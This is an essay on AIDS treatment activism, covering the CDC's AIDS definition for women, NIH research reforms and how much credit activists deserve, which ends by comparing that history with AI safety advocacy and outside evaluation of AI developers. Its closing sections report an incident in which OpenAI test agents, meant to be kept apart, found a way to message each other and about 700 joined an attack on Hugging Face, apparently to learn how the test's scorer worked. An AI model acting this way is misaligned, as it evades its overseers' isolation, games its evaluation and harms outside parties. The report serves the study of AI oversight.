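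*Litigating Risk*, a history of the campaign to change this, describes a 23-year-old woman called Sandra who had HIV, a CD4 count between 200 and 300, severe pelvic inflammatory disease, weight loss and shortness of breath. The agency turned her down three times. Her two children were in foster care because she could not afford better housing.

In October 1990 the lawyer Terry McGovern sued the government on behalf of Sandra and others in *S.P. v. Sullivan*. She argued that the agency had not properly weighed its applicants' medical evidence, that it discriminated against women, and that it had made its rules without public comment. Hundreds of people demonstrated in Washington the same day, some with signs reading "Women Don't Get AIDS. They Just Die From It." One of the speakers, Katrina Haslip, had organised women with HIV while in prison. Her CD4 count was 47, and she told the crowd that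 the agency had given her $18 in cash and $33 in food stamps.

Haslip and other ACT UP members met CDC officials in Atlanta that November. The officials agreed that their system was missing women. But they said the definition was meant to track the epidemic, and that they had repeatedly asked the Social Security Administration to stop using it for benefits. Pelvic inflammatory disease and yeast infections are common in women without HIV, so adding them could produce many false cases. The activists answered that the CDC had based its early definitions for gay men on very little data, and was now asking women for proof.

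The CDC was right that a definition for counting cases should not also decide who gets benefits. Its worry about false cases was weaker, because it could have required a positive HIV test. It would then have miscounted only women with HIV whose pelvic disease had another cause. Officials said they knew too little about HIV in women to change the definition. The activists' best point was that officials knew so little partly because researchers had mostly studied men. Waiting for more evidence is reasonable if someone is collecting it, but can otherwise delay a decision indefinitely.

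The CDC preferred to count everyone with HIV and fewer than 200 CD4 cells as an AIDS case. ACT UP had asked for this in December 1990, but had also asked for gynaecological conditions to be included. The same cell count would apply to men and women, but McGovern and others pointed out that doctors often did not suspect HIV in women, so might not order the test, and that poor patients might be unable to pay for it. The activists eventually narrowed their list. McGovern thought the CDC would accept only conditions backed by solid evidence, and invasive cervical cancer was the only gynaecological condition that met this standard.

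The CDC announced the new definition, which included both the CD4 threshold and invasive cervical cancer, in December 1992, and it took effect the next month. Officials credited new data for the change, while activists credited their campaign. Haslip died at 33, shortly before the change took effect, and the CDC did not count her death as an AIDS death.

The CD4 threshold probably added far more women to the AIDS case count than cervical cancer did. The CDC had expected its changes to increase the number of living AIDS cases by 52 percent. The 1993 benefits rule was closer to what activists had wanted, because the Social Security Administration added pelvic inflammatory disease as well as cervical cancer. By the lawyers' account, the agency found almost every plaintiff disabled from the date she had applied, but its decisions came one to five years late.

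A new definition changes whom officials count, but doctors also need to know how to treat women with HIV. Activists had therefore also distributed a research agenda for women at the first national conference on women and HIV. They wanted studies of how the disease progressed in women, which the conference recommended. Twenty-five women with HIV interrupted a speech there by Daniel Hoth of NIAID to demand, among other things, that researchers let women into clinical trials.

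### From drug approval to basic science

Activists had focused first on the FDA and then on the NIH and its trials, but by 1992 some doubted that better trials would be enough. In TAG's review of the NIH programme, Gregg Gonsalves and Mark Harrington asked what was gained by speeding up approval if the result was more drugs as poor as AZT. They wrote that preventing infections often just let people live long enough to develop lymphoma, severe weight loss or brain disease.

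Gonsalves and Harrington concluded that the most important neglected question was how HIV destroys the immune system. *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (National Academies, 1991) gives some support to the charge of neglect. Basic research fell from about 43 percent of the NIH's AIDS spending in 1983 to 31 percent in 1990, a smaller share than in most other NIH programmes. But total AIDS spending grew from $22 million to $744 million over the same period, so by these figures the money for basic research rose about twenty-five-fold. Gonsalves and Harrington's more specific complaint was that too many scientists studied the virus in laboratory dishes and too few studied what it did to the immune system of a living person.

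The expert committee behind the 1991 National Academy Press report decided not to evaluate the AIDS research agenda in detail because it thought this would take large groups of experts from many fields, and more time and money than it had. Gonsalves and Harrington attempted a similar evaluation, spending several months going through summaries of 2,625 grants and contracts from 1991, along with budgets and plans from 18 parts of the NIH.

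Reading summaries is a good way to find out where money goes and which subjects are missing, but a poor way to judge the quality of the research. The activists admitted that nearly every funded project looks good on paper. They also admitted that their expertise in clinical trials had come from experience, which most of them lacked in basic science. Gonsalves was a partial exception, since he had worked in a genetics laboratory at Columbia University.

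Harrington also contributed his own tissue to research. In April 1992 he had a lymph-node biopsy at a New York hospital, and an immunologist from Fauci's laboratory packed the tissue in ice and flew it to the NIH. Scientists still thought that HIV lay dormant during the long quiet stage of infection. Harrington had a healthy CD4 count of 660, but Don Kotler, the doctor he had seen in New York, said his lymph nodes were "crammed with virus". Harrington (2012), in *TAG at 20 Early Campaigns*, recalled showing giant slides of the tissue at the Amsterdam AIDS conference that July, where TAG also released its review. The biopsy showed why scientists should study tissue from patients, although one patient's lymph node could not settle how HIV causes disease.

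TAG wanted a central office with the power to direct AIDS research, but it also wanted more money for grants in which scientists choose their own questions. In 1989 ACT UP had blamed the lack of progress on the NIH's reliance on scientists' own proposals. These positions are easier to reconcile if they apply to different kinds of research. In 1989 diclazuril clearly needed testing, so a manager could have ordered a trial. But nobody knew which experiment would explain the destruction of CD4 cells, so it made sense to pay many scientists to try different ideas.

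### What the Office of AIDS Research could do

The NIH already had an Office of AIDS Research in 1992, but it had little power. The office collected the institutes' budget requests and could cut them on their way to the president. For 1993 the institutes asked for $1.33 billion, and the office cut this to $1.2 billion before other officials cut it to $873 million. But Congress gave the money directly to each institute, and the office could not make an institute spend it as promised. The National Library of Medicine and the nursing research centre had refused to follow its suggestions. Fauci ran both the office and NIAID, which received about half of the AIDS money, so he was supposed to oversee his own institute and its rivals.

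Gonsalves and Harrington wanted to give the office control of the money and a director who did not also run an institute. Both proposals went into the NIH Revitalization Act, which Senator Edward Kennedy introduced in January 1993, the day after Bill Clinton became president. By Harrington's account, the office gained several powers:

- It would write a yearly plan for AIDS research, with advice from outside scientists.
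- It would propose a single AIDS budget for the whole NIH and distribute the money to the institutes according to the plan.
- It could move AIDS money from one institute to another.
- It would have an emergency fund to spend at its own discretion.

Treatment Action Group's *tagline* (2019) likewise describes the power to move money according to agreed priorities as a main result of the law. The office could move money to a condition that an institute neglected, but it could not make Congress provide more money or make good scientists apply for grants.

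The institute directors opposed the change, and several scientific societies testified against it. Harrington says the directors did not want to lose control of their budgets, which is surely part of the reason. A better argument against the change was that a central office's mistakes can affect the whole field, while eighteen separate institutes are unlikely to all neglect the same things. TAG answered that the institutes were already leaving gaps and duplicating one another's work. David Ho, a leading AIDS scientist in New York, testified for the bill although he risked offending the people who funded his research. A House committee preserved the office's power over the budget by one vote.

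Clinton signed the law containing TAG's reforms on 10 June 1993. In the Senate, conservatives had amended the same bill to keep immigrants with HIV out of the country, a policy that Harrington considered racist.

The office got its own director, the immunologist William Paul, in February 1994. A year later he appointed a panel of more than 100 outside experts, including representatives of people with HIV, to review all the NIH's AIDS research. TAG had proposed an outside review in 1992. The government's announcement of the panel's report, reproduced by ScienceBlog (1996), called the panel's work the first comprehensive review of the programme. The panel recommended more basic research, a centre for vaccine research and better coordination of trials, and the NIH later set up the vaccine centre.

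Funding for AIDS research also grew, although more slowly than Harrington claims. He writes that the NIH's AIDS budget doubled in Clinton's first term, but the announcement gives $1.4 billion for 1996, about two-thirds more than in 1992. The budget reached $2.4 billion by 2002, but by then Congress was doubling the budget of the whole NIH.

Harrington also credits the campaign with a surge in basic science that led to new discoveries. In 1995 and 1996 several laboratories identified two molecules besides CD4 that HIV needs to enter a cell. One of them, CCR5, became the target of a drug that the FDA approved in 2007. Some people inherit a form of CCR5 that protects them from infection. In the early 1990s Gonsalves had urged the NIH to study people who stayed uninfected despite repeated exposure, so activists had picked a good question. The new budget powers are less likely to have mattered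 much, because the discoveries came only a year or two after Paul took office.

### What stayed undone

Activists never got the institutes to coordinate their clinical trials properly, though they asked for this in 1992 and the outside panel recommended it again in 1996. Pelvic inflammatory disease stayed out of the CDC's definition. Twenty years after TAG's review, Harrington wrote that a vaccine and a widely available cure were still out of reach, although both had been priorities for years. Scientists were by then studying both without success, so "undone science" no longer describes them.

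New priorities could also displace other research. In 1990 Congress set aside $40 million for research on children with AIDS but provided no extra money, so the NIH took it from trials for adults. Children needed the research, but funding it this way meant fewer trials for adults, so Gonsalves and Harrington asked Congress to stop ordering new programmes without funding them.

The most harmful gap in research may have been the lack of early three-drug trials in people new to treatment. Hardly anyone campaigned for them. In the early 1990s the ACTG tested AZT, ddI and a newer drug, nevirapine, together in people who had already taken AZT. Many had virus resistant to AZT, and the results were disappointing. By Harrington's account, this discouraged researchers from trying three drugs in people new to treatment. When another group finally did so, virus in the blood fell too low to measure in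 half of the participants. The results came out in 1996, the year combination treatment began to spread anyway. ACT UP had asked for research on combinations in 1989, but had not said that the patients should be new to treatment. Activists had instead worked hard to open trials to people who had already taken other drugs.

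## Causation: how much of the change was due to activists

The movement's admirers have often credited it with whatever happened next. Some credited a single demonstration with an FDA plan that officials announced the same week, and Harrington credited the 1993 budget reforms with discoveries that came too soon afterwards. Stated more carefully, the claim that activists caused the changes goes like this:

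1. The institutions that tested and approved AIDS drugs were slow, or neglected questions that mattered to patients.
2. Activists asked for specific changes.
3. The institutions then made those changes, or something close to them.
4. Without the activists, the institutions would not have made them when they did.

The second step is the safest, because ACT UP put its demands in writing in *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* before most of the changes happened. The first step fits AIDS research better than it fits the FDA. Olson (2002) put the FDA's average review of a new drug between 1980 and 1992 at about two and a half years, but the agency approved AZT in under four months. According to Davis and Abraham's *The Political Economy of 'Innovative' Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era* (2013), the FDA had no new application for an HIV drug to delay when demonstrators surrounded its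 headquarters in October 1988.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step, which is a claim about timing. It can be true even if every change would have come eventually. A three-year delay would have mattered a great deal to people who expected to live only two more years.

### What was already under way

For *The Social Impact Of AIDS In The United States* (1993), a National Research Council expert panel studied six American institutions, from public health to prisons, and concluded that AIDS had not significantly altered the structure or direction of any of them. The panel expected the epidemic's lasting effect to be more like that of the 1918 influenza, which society largely forgot, than that of the Black Death. Even in drug testing and regulation, the panel thought AIDS had mostly accelerated changes already under way.

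But the panel also called the result the most significant re-evaluation of drug research and regulation since the Second World War. It expected few of the changes to last, but among those few was the greater willingness of researchers and health officials to work with outsiders. These findings can be reconciled because the fourth step only requires that activists accelerated something. The panel was also writing too early to judge what would last. Its account of drug regulation stopped in late 1991, before the final rule on accelerated approval.

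Davis and Abraham make a stronger case against crediting the activists. They argue that the drug industry and its political allies were behind most of the faster approvals, and much of their evidence predates ACT UP. In 1974 the FDA began ranking applications by medical promise so it could review the best ones sooner. President Reagan took office in 1981 promising to reduce regulation, and that year he gave the White House budget office power over agencies' rules (Stubblefield, *HIV/AIDS Treatment Regulation*, 2026). In 1985 the FDA began accepting summaries of trial data in place of a detailed record for most patients, a change its managers expected to cut six months from a review.

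Officials also seem to have been under pressure to approve more drugs each year. From 1980 to 1985, the FDA made 30 percent of its innovative drug approvals in December, and in 1985 alone December's share was more than half. If approvals had been spread evenly over the year, that share would have been about 8 percent.

Davis and Abraham's best evidence comes from Europe. British regulators cut the time they took to process a new drug from 154 working days in 1989 to 67 in 1993. Swedish regulators cut their approval times by more than half over the same years, and German regulators had halved theirs by 1996. Governments in all three countries were responding to complaints from drug companies. Davis and Abraham found little or no sign that patients had campaigned for the changes.

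This makes it likely that American reviews would have become faster without activists. But activists also wanted to change how much evidence an application needed and who could have a drug before approval. Britain provides some evidence that they influenced the first of these. Its government was just as friendly to industry, but it refused to license ddI on the basis of CD4 counts. This was one decision about one drug, and the two countries differed in other ways, but it suggests that pressure from industry was not enough to make regulators accept weaker evidence.

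Critics of American drug regulation had been losing the argument for years. According to The Public Interest, the industry lobbied for easier approval, but the consumer group Public Citizen and liberal Democrats in Congress blocked it. Cancer patients went to court for the right to take laetrile, a quack remedy. They won at first but lost in the Supreme Court in 1979, and an appeals court then rejected their claim that the ban violated their privacy. *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution* (Grossman, 2016) recounts this history in its notes and treats the AIDS campaign as a lasting change in the principles of American drug law. *New Rules for New Drugs* (Edgar and Rothman, 1990) also presents AIDS as the reason the FDA's rules were moving from minimising risk towards encouraging innovation.

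The ideas were old but had mostly failed until the late 1980s. The epidemic and the activists were both new, so their effects are hard to separate. The activists' claim to credit holds up much better for some of the four main changes than for others.

### Early access

The case for crediting activists is weakest for the treatment IND, the 1987 rule on access to unapproved drugs. Grossman traces the proposal to June 1983, before either Project Inform or ACT UP existed, although the National Academies wrote that the FDA issued the rule under pressure from AIDS activists. The FDA published a revised version on 19 March 1987, the month ACT UP started, and the final rule on 22 May. Activists such as Martin Delaney were lobbying by then and may have helped the rule along, but they did not originate it.

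The same is true of the 1988 policy on importing unapproved drugs for personal use, because the FDA's internal manual had allowed such imports since 1977. In 1984 the agency also let doctors give ganciclovir to people with AIDS on laboratory evidence alone, before its manufacturer had begun human trials.

However, officials did not have to use these rules generously. By July 1988 the FDA had approved only one of four requests for a treatment IND for an AIDS-related drug, compared with four of eight for other diseases. These numbers are tiny, but they give some support to the activists' complaint that the rules provided little early access in practice.

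Activists probably made more difference to how widely patients could get a drug. Levi found that Bristol-Myers had been willing to consider releasing ddI early before the publicity about it, and thought some form of compassionate release might have happened anyway. The company and the FDA had at first wanted a narrow release, so the activists' effect was roughly the difference between a narrow release and the actual one, which reached about 20,000 people.

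Industry cannot explain this difference. Frank Young, the FDA's commissioner, told Delaney that the drug companies' trade association "would not live with" the treatment IND proposal of March 1987. Davis and Abraham also say the industry worried that special measures for AIDS would distract the FDA from speeding up approval of other drugs. Competition between Young and Anthony Fauci helped, but they were competing for the activists' approval. The emergency itself surely mattered too, and Davis and Abraham rank it above patients' demands as a reason for the treatment IND.

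### Trial design and committee seats

Deregulation is a poor explanation for the changes in trial design, since nobody in the White House seems to have cared whether people in an AZT trial could also take pentamidine. The influence of cancer research is a stronger alternative to activism, because statisticians in that field already favoured simpler trials with broader entry rules. In September 1989 NIAID gave a large contract for statistical work to a centre at the Harvard School of Public Health, whose senior statisticians had long experience of cancer trials. They would probably have brought some of these ideas with them even if ACT UP had not asked for them.

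Patients who broke trial rules also put pressure on researchers, without being organised. For both reasons, trials would probably have become more flexible during the 1990s without activists. Activists told researchers why patients were cheating and gave the statisticians who wanted reform a base of support. This may have brought the changes forward by a year or two, though that figure is a guess.

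The committee seats are much harder to explain without the activists. No company or government office had been asking for people with AIDS to vote on research plans. The National Academies could not tell whether activists had been "banging down the door" in late 1989 or researchers had invited them in. But several activists had turned up uninvited before any researcher offered them a seat.

### Accelerated approval

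The FDA loosened its approval standards in two stages, beginning with its October 1988 plan to let some drugs skip phase 3. In July, three months before the demonstration at FDA headquarters, Vice President George Bush had urged Young to write such a rule. Bush chaired the White House task force on deregulation, which the White House had disbanded in 1983 and revived in December 1986, before ACT UP existed.

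Companies then shaped the details by persuading the FDA to include severely debilitating illnesses such as Alzheimer's disease and arthritis, and to drop a plan to require post-approval studies.

The second stage was the 1992 rule on surrogate markers. According to Davis and Abraham, the FDA wanted to limit the rule to life-threatening diseases with no other treatment. The agency negotiated it in November 1991 with the health secretary and Vice President Quayle's Council on Competitiveness, and companies got it extended to any "serious" illness. Jeffrey Nesbit, then chief of staff to the FDA's commissioner, attributed this to industry lobbying.

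Davis and Abraham credit AIDS activists and NIAID with speeding up the acceptance of CD4 counts, which they think benefited patients. Cancer patients, by contrast, had little to do with the decisions to accept tumour shrinkage as the sole basis for approving a drug. The FDA's own cancer advisers opposed this in 1985, but a government committee recommended it in 1990, and the Clinton administration told the FDA to accept it in 1996. AIDS activists therefore deserve a good deal of the credit for accelerated approval of AIDS drugs, but less of the credit or blame for its spread to other diseases.

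Activists and deregulators may both have been necessary for the 1992 rule. The deregulators held the offices that negotiated it, but their opponents in Congress had stopped similar ideas before. As late as 1987, Senator Edward Kennedy condemned the FDA's treatment IND proposal. It was presumably harder for a liberal Democrat to object once people with AIDS were asking for faster access. The conservative Heritage Foundation used patients' need for underground drugs to argue for abolishing the FDA's power to block new drugs, which was far more than most activists wanted.

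The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers one explanation of why officials might listen to patients after resisting companies. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the FDA's conduct depends heavily on protecting its reputation. Voters can discount a company's complaint about delay because the company wants to sell its drug, so the same complaint from a dying patient does the agency more harm. One senior FDA official told Davis and Abraham that AIDS patients had made the agency see that it was "protecting people to death". Davis and Abraham reply that FDA managers had already made faster approval of important drugs a goal in 1985. Officials also had a reason to credit the patients, since yielding to dying patients sounds better than yielding to the drug industry.

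*Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, praised its history but found it less useful on what motivates regulators. Concern for reputation could explain either fast approval, to avoid blame for delay, or slow approval, to avoid blame for harm. The theory therefore needs an independent way to tell which kind of blame an agency fears more.

### Research priorities

Treatment activists cannot have caused most of the growth in AIDS research money, because the NIH's AIDS budget had already grown enormously by the time ACT UP demonstrated there in 1990. AIDS was the first major epidemic of a deadly infectious disease in the United States in decades, and the National Academies treated its scale and novelty as reasons to give it priority. But the National Research Council thought governments had been slow to respond, partly because they were holding down spending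 and partly because they associated AIDS with gay men and drug users. Other AIDS organisations had been lobbying for money since the early 1980s and probably deserve more credit for the growth than the treatment activists do.

The treatment activists have a better claim to credit for the new powers of the Office of AIDS Research. TAG had published its proposals before the bill existed. The margin in a House committee was one vote, so TAG's lobbying, like that of everyone else who lobbied for the bill, could easily have been decisive.

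### What the statistics add

A single history cannot show what would have happened without activists. Comparing many drugs or diseases helps, because some have strong patient groups and others have none.

In 2002, Carpenter compared FDA review times for different drugs. After controlling for many clinical factors, he found that the FDA reviewed a drug faster when the richest organisation for its disease had more money and when the disease got more media coverage. Review times also varied with the number of patient groups, but not linearly. The party and ideology of presidents and congressional majorities made no apparent difference.

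This supports the idea that patients influence the FDA, and it counts somewhat against the deregulation account. But there have been few presidents to compare, so the comparison could easily miss a real effect. Presidents can also change the rules for all drugs without changing which ones come first. Rich patient groups may form around diseases for which good drugs are on the way, and the FDA might review those drugs quickly even without the groups' influence.

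Growth in the FDA's staff is another explanation for faster reviews. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people added to the staff. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies for drug reviews, and officials expected the fees to pay for about 600 more reviewers. At that rate, the new reviewers would shorten a review by almost 20 months. The median review of an ordinary new drug fell by about 13 months between 1993 and 1997, from 27.2 to 14.4. The estimate probably does not hold for such a large increase in staff, but the extra reviewers could plausibly account for the whole fall.

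Activists still contributed to the fall by helping to bring about the fee law. Olson says complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies led to the law. The companies also had a large say in the result, because they agreed to pay only if the FDA spent the money on new drug reviews and made specific improvements.

In a 2012 study of 53 diseases over 19 years, the sociologist Rachel Best found that diseases with more advocacy gained more federal research funding. She also argued that advocates had led Congress to see patients as the beneficiaries of research money and to compare diseases by dollars per death. In a 2015 study of rare diseases, Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat found that lobbying was associated with more requests from Congress for research on a disease, and that these non-binding requests were associated with more NIH funding. Lobbying could therefore increase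 funding by prompting such requests.

Advocacy was not randomly assigned to diseases in either study, so a scientific breakthrough might have attracted both lobbyists and grants. Following the same diseases over time controls for fixed differences between them, such as how they spread, but not for a breakthrough during the study. All of these studies also measure the typical effects of patient groups, and AIDS activism was far from typical.

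### Whether other patients paid for it

In 1999 Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe compared the NIH's 1996 spending on 29 conditions with the harm each one did in the United States. Spending had no clear relation to how many people had a disease and only a weak one to how many it killed. It was more closely related to the years of healthy life lost. By that measure, AIDS and breast cancer were among the generously funded diseases, while chronic lung disease received little.

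The comparison shows that need alone did not decide where the money went, and smokers with lung disease had no activist group like ACT UP. It does not show that AIDS received too much money, because an infectious disease can spread if researchers neglect it, most people with HIV lived outside the United States, and some diseases offer better scientific opportunities than others.

Priorities can also outlast the reasons for them. For years the NIH informally reserved about a tenth of its budget for AIDS research, and it ended the practice in 2015, nearly two decades after combination treatment had cut American deaths. Activists could fairly answer that they had asked for more money for the whole NIH. Whether AIDS research took money from other diseases depends on whether Congress would otherwise have spent it on them, which nobody can observe.

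The FDA was less able to avoid a conflict. According to a history of the agency cited by Davis and Abraham, it diverted 400 employees to AIDS work during the 1980s, while its staff was shrinking. Its seizures, injunctions and prosecutions fell from 500 in 1980 to 173 in 1989, partly because managers were moving people into drug review. Other patients apparently did not wait longer for new drugs, since the average approval time for all drugs fell from 33 months in 1987 to 19 in 1992. Any harm probably fell on consumers whom the agency would otherwise have protected from bad products.

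### Other patient movements

Breast cancer advocates came closest to repeating the AIDS activists' success. They formed a national coalition in 1991, and the next year Congress put $210 million for breast cancer research into the Army's budget. Advocates later sat on the panels that reviewed proposals for the money. They had advantages over AIDS activists, including many more patients and far less stigma.

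Breast cancer activists also had a failure that the early AIDS activists narrowly avoided. In the 1990s patients, doctors and lawyers pressed American insurers to pay for very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. Because women could get the treatment without joining a trial, researchers struggled to enrol enough patients. Most of the first large trials, reported in 1999, found that the treatment did not help women live longer, and the main exception turned out to be fraudulent. By then many thousands of women had gone through the harsh and sometimes fatal treatment.

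Campaigners for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement and usually kills within a few years, also won early access. In 2022, under heavy pressure from patients, the FDA approved the drug Relyvrio after a trial of only 137 people. A larger trial failed in 2024 and the company withdrew the drug, as it had promised. ALS patients are as desperate as AIDS patients were in 1989, and their organisations have raised large sums, but researchers understand ALS less well than AIDS and have found no equivalent of the protease inhibitors.

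Lyme disease is a bacterial infection spread by ticks. Some patients whose symptoms persist after treatment believe they are still infected and want to take antibiotics for months or years. Their powerful allies included Connecticut's attorney general, who in 2006 began an antitrust investigation of the infectious disease society whose guidelines advised against such treatment. The society agreed to have a new panel review the guidelines, and in 2010 the panel upheld them. Randomised trials had found little lasting benefit from longer courses of antibiotics, and the treatment can cause serious harm. These patients gained political influence, but they gained little credibility among researchers, mainly because the evidence went against their central claim and many of them did not accept that evidence.

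People with chronic fatigue syndrome, also called ME/CFS, developed a high level of lay expertise, but it produced no drug and little research money. A British trial called PACE reported in 2011 that gradually increasing exercise helped patients. Patients criticised its methods and spent years trying to get the data, which a tribunal ordered the university to release in 2016. Their reanalysis found much lower recovery rates than the researchers had published, and in 2021 Britain's guideline body stopped recommending the treatment. However, there was no agreed laboratory test for the disease and no company with a promising treatment, and many patients were too ill to leave home to protest.

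Patients with long COVID, the lasting symptoms that follow some coronavirus infections, received recognition and research money much sooner than AIDS patients had. They helped name the condition and published their own surveys in 2020, and that December Congress gave the NIH $1.15 billion to study it. Patient groups then complained that the programme spent too much on observing the illness and too little on testing treatments. In 2025 the US health department closed its long COVID office, and the FDA had not yet approved a drug for the condition. Unlike AIDS researchers, those studying long COVID had no drug comparable to AZT to debate.

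Taken together, these cases suggest some conditions under which patients can change research:

- Researchers need something from them, such as volunteers who will stay in a trial.
- There is something specific to test, and a result that both sides will accept.
- Powerful people have their own reasons to want some of the same changes.
- Enough patients are well enough to organise, preferably through groups that already exist.
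- Activists change their demands when the evidence goes against them.

AIDS activists had all five conditions from about 1989, although the fifth developed slowly. The long quiet stage of HIV infection gave them the fourth, which may be the most unusual feature of the case. The fifth has more effect on whether the changes help patients than on whether activists win them, as the chemotherapy campaign shows.

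This list is weak evidence because it has five conditions and rests on six movements, so many different combinations would fit the results equally well. AIDS activism is also famous because it succeeded, and historians are less likely to study movements that did everything right but failed. The conditions are also hard to separate, since a disease with a promising drug attracts companies, volunteers and organised patients at the same time. Even Grossman, in *FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient*, wrote that how much patients actually affected FDA decisions "remains unclear", although he had no doubt that they had far more influence than forty years earlier.

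## Whether AI safety advocates can gain comparable standing

Treatment activists got a hearing because they had learned the science and could claim to speak for people with AIDS. AI safety advocates want a similar hearing from governments and from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable AI systems. Many fear that these companies will build AI that people cannot control. Writers on the subject usually compare the movement with the climate campaign, though in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* one organiser prefers a comparison with the British campaign against slavery. Nobody seems to have published a long comparison with AIDS activism, so this one is new and critics have not yet tested it.

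### Who the advocates are

By late 2026 AI safety advocates included independent evaluators, research non-profits, campaign groups and public communicators. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test AI systems and examine how companies control them. They might not call themselves advocates, but they press for more outside scrutiny. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit, has long argued that superhuman AI could kill everyone. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful systems. John Sherman, who spent decades in television and video production, explains the danger to people who don't read technical papers.

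Many AI safety advocates are trained researchers, and some used to work for the developers, so "lay" does not describe most of the evaluators. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, a research company that now assesses its models, for more than $5 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). No drug company would have considered buying Treatment Action Group. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter, had to show researchers that he could understand cytomegalovirus. METR's staff don't have to prove that they understand AI, but they do have to get access to what the companies know and stay independent while they have it.

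Sherman's background is closer to that of the AIDS activists. He told Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that until a couple of years earlier he "didn't know anything about AI". But he set out to spread the warning, not to master the research as Harrington had. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he talked of burning down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. In ACT UP, the people who read the trial protocols were often the same people who blocked traffic. In AI safety, the experts and the protesters are mostly different people, so the experts have no crowd of supporters and the protesters have little technical authority.

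### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own, on hacking exercises. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

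OpenAI first planned to host them for two days. After they asked how it had put the data together and pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice, for six days in all. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI drew on their work for its own report. OpenAI gave these outsiders some of its most sensitive records and answered their objections with more data, which is good evidence that it accepted their competence.

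OpenAI gave the investigators generous access but on restrictive terms. It set the dates and the questions, and its own handling of the attack and its plans to prevent another were outside the scope. It could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the arrangement, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

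Each of the three would have had to read about 72 extremely long transcripts a day to finish them all during their six days on site. They left much of the reading to AI programs instead. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt's later remark that the programs' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

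A footnote to the report describes a pressure that more time would not relieve as easily. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They wrote that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but that they stood by their conclusions. They were honest about the pressure, but a reader still can't tell how the report would have read if METR had not needed another invitation. By contrast, AIDS activists already had seats at the ACTG when Harrington attacked its trials in 1993.

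METR had asked for more than this. In July it proposed that independent investigators trace an agent's misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What became of the September promises

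METR's earlier work with developers had been informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes pilot tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and argues that evaluators need formal agreements on access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators would work inside the company, observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff.

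Evaluators had a good argument for wanting this. Outsiders had often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which testing the model alone doesn't reveal.

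Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI named its four assessors in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ a good deal:

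| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company computers and office space, and systems access much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
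| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and records; OpenAI approves which employees they may interview | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | After OpenAI has removed confidential information |
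| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, with approved models, documents and researchers | After OpenAI has removed confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack and one of three safety employees it later fired, called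 Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that this work had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

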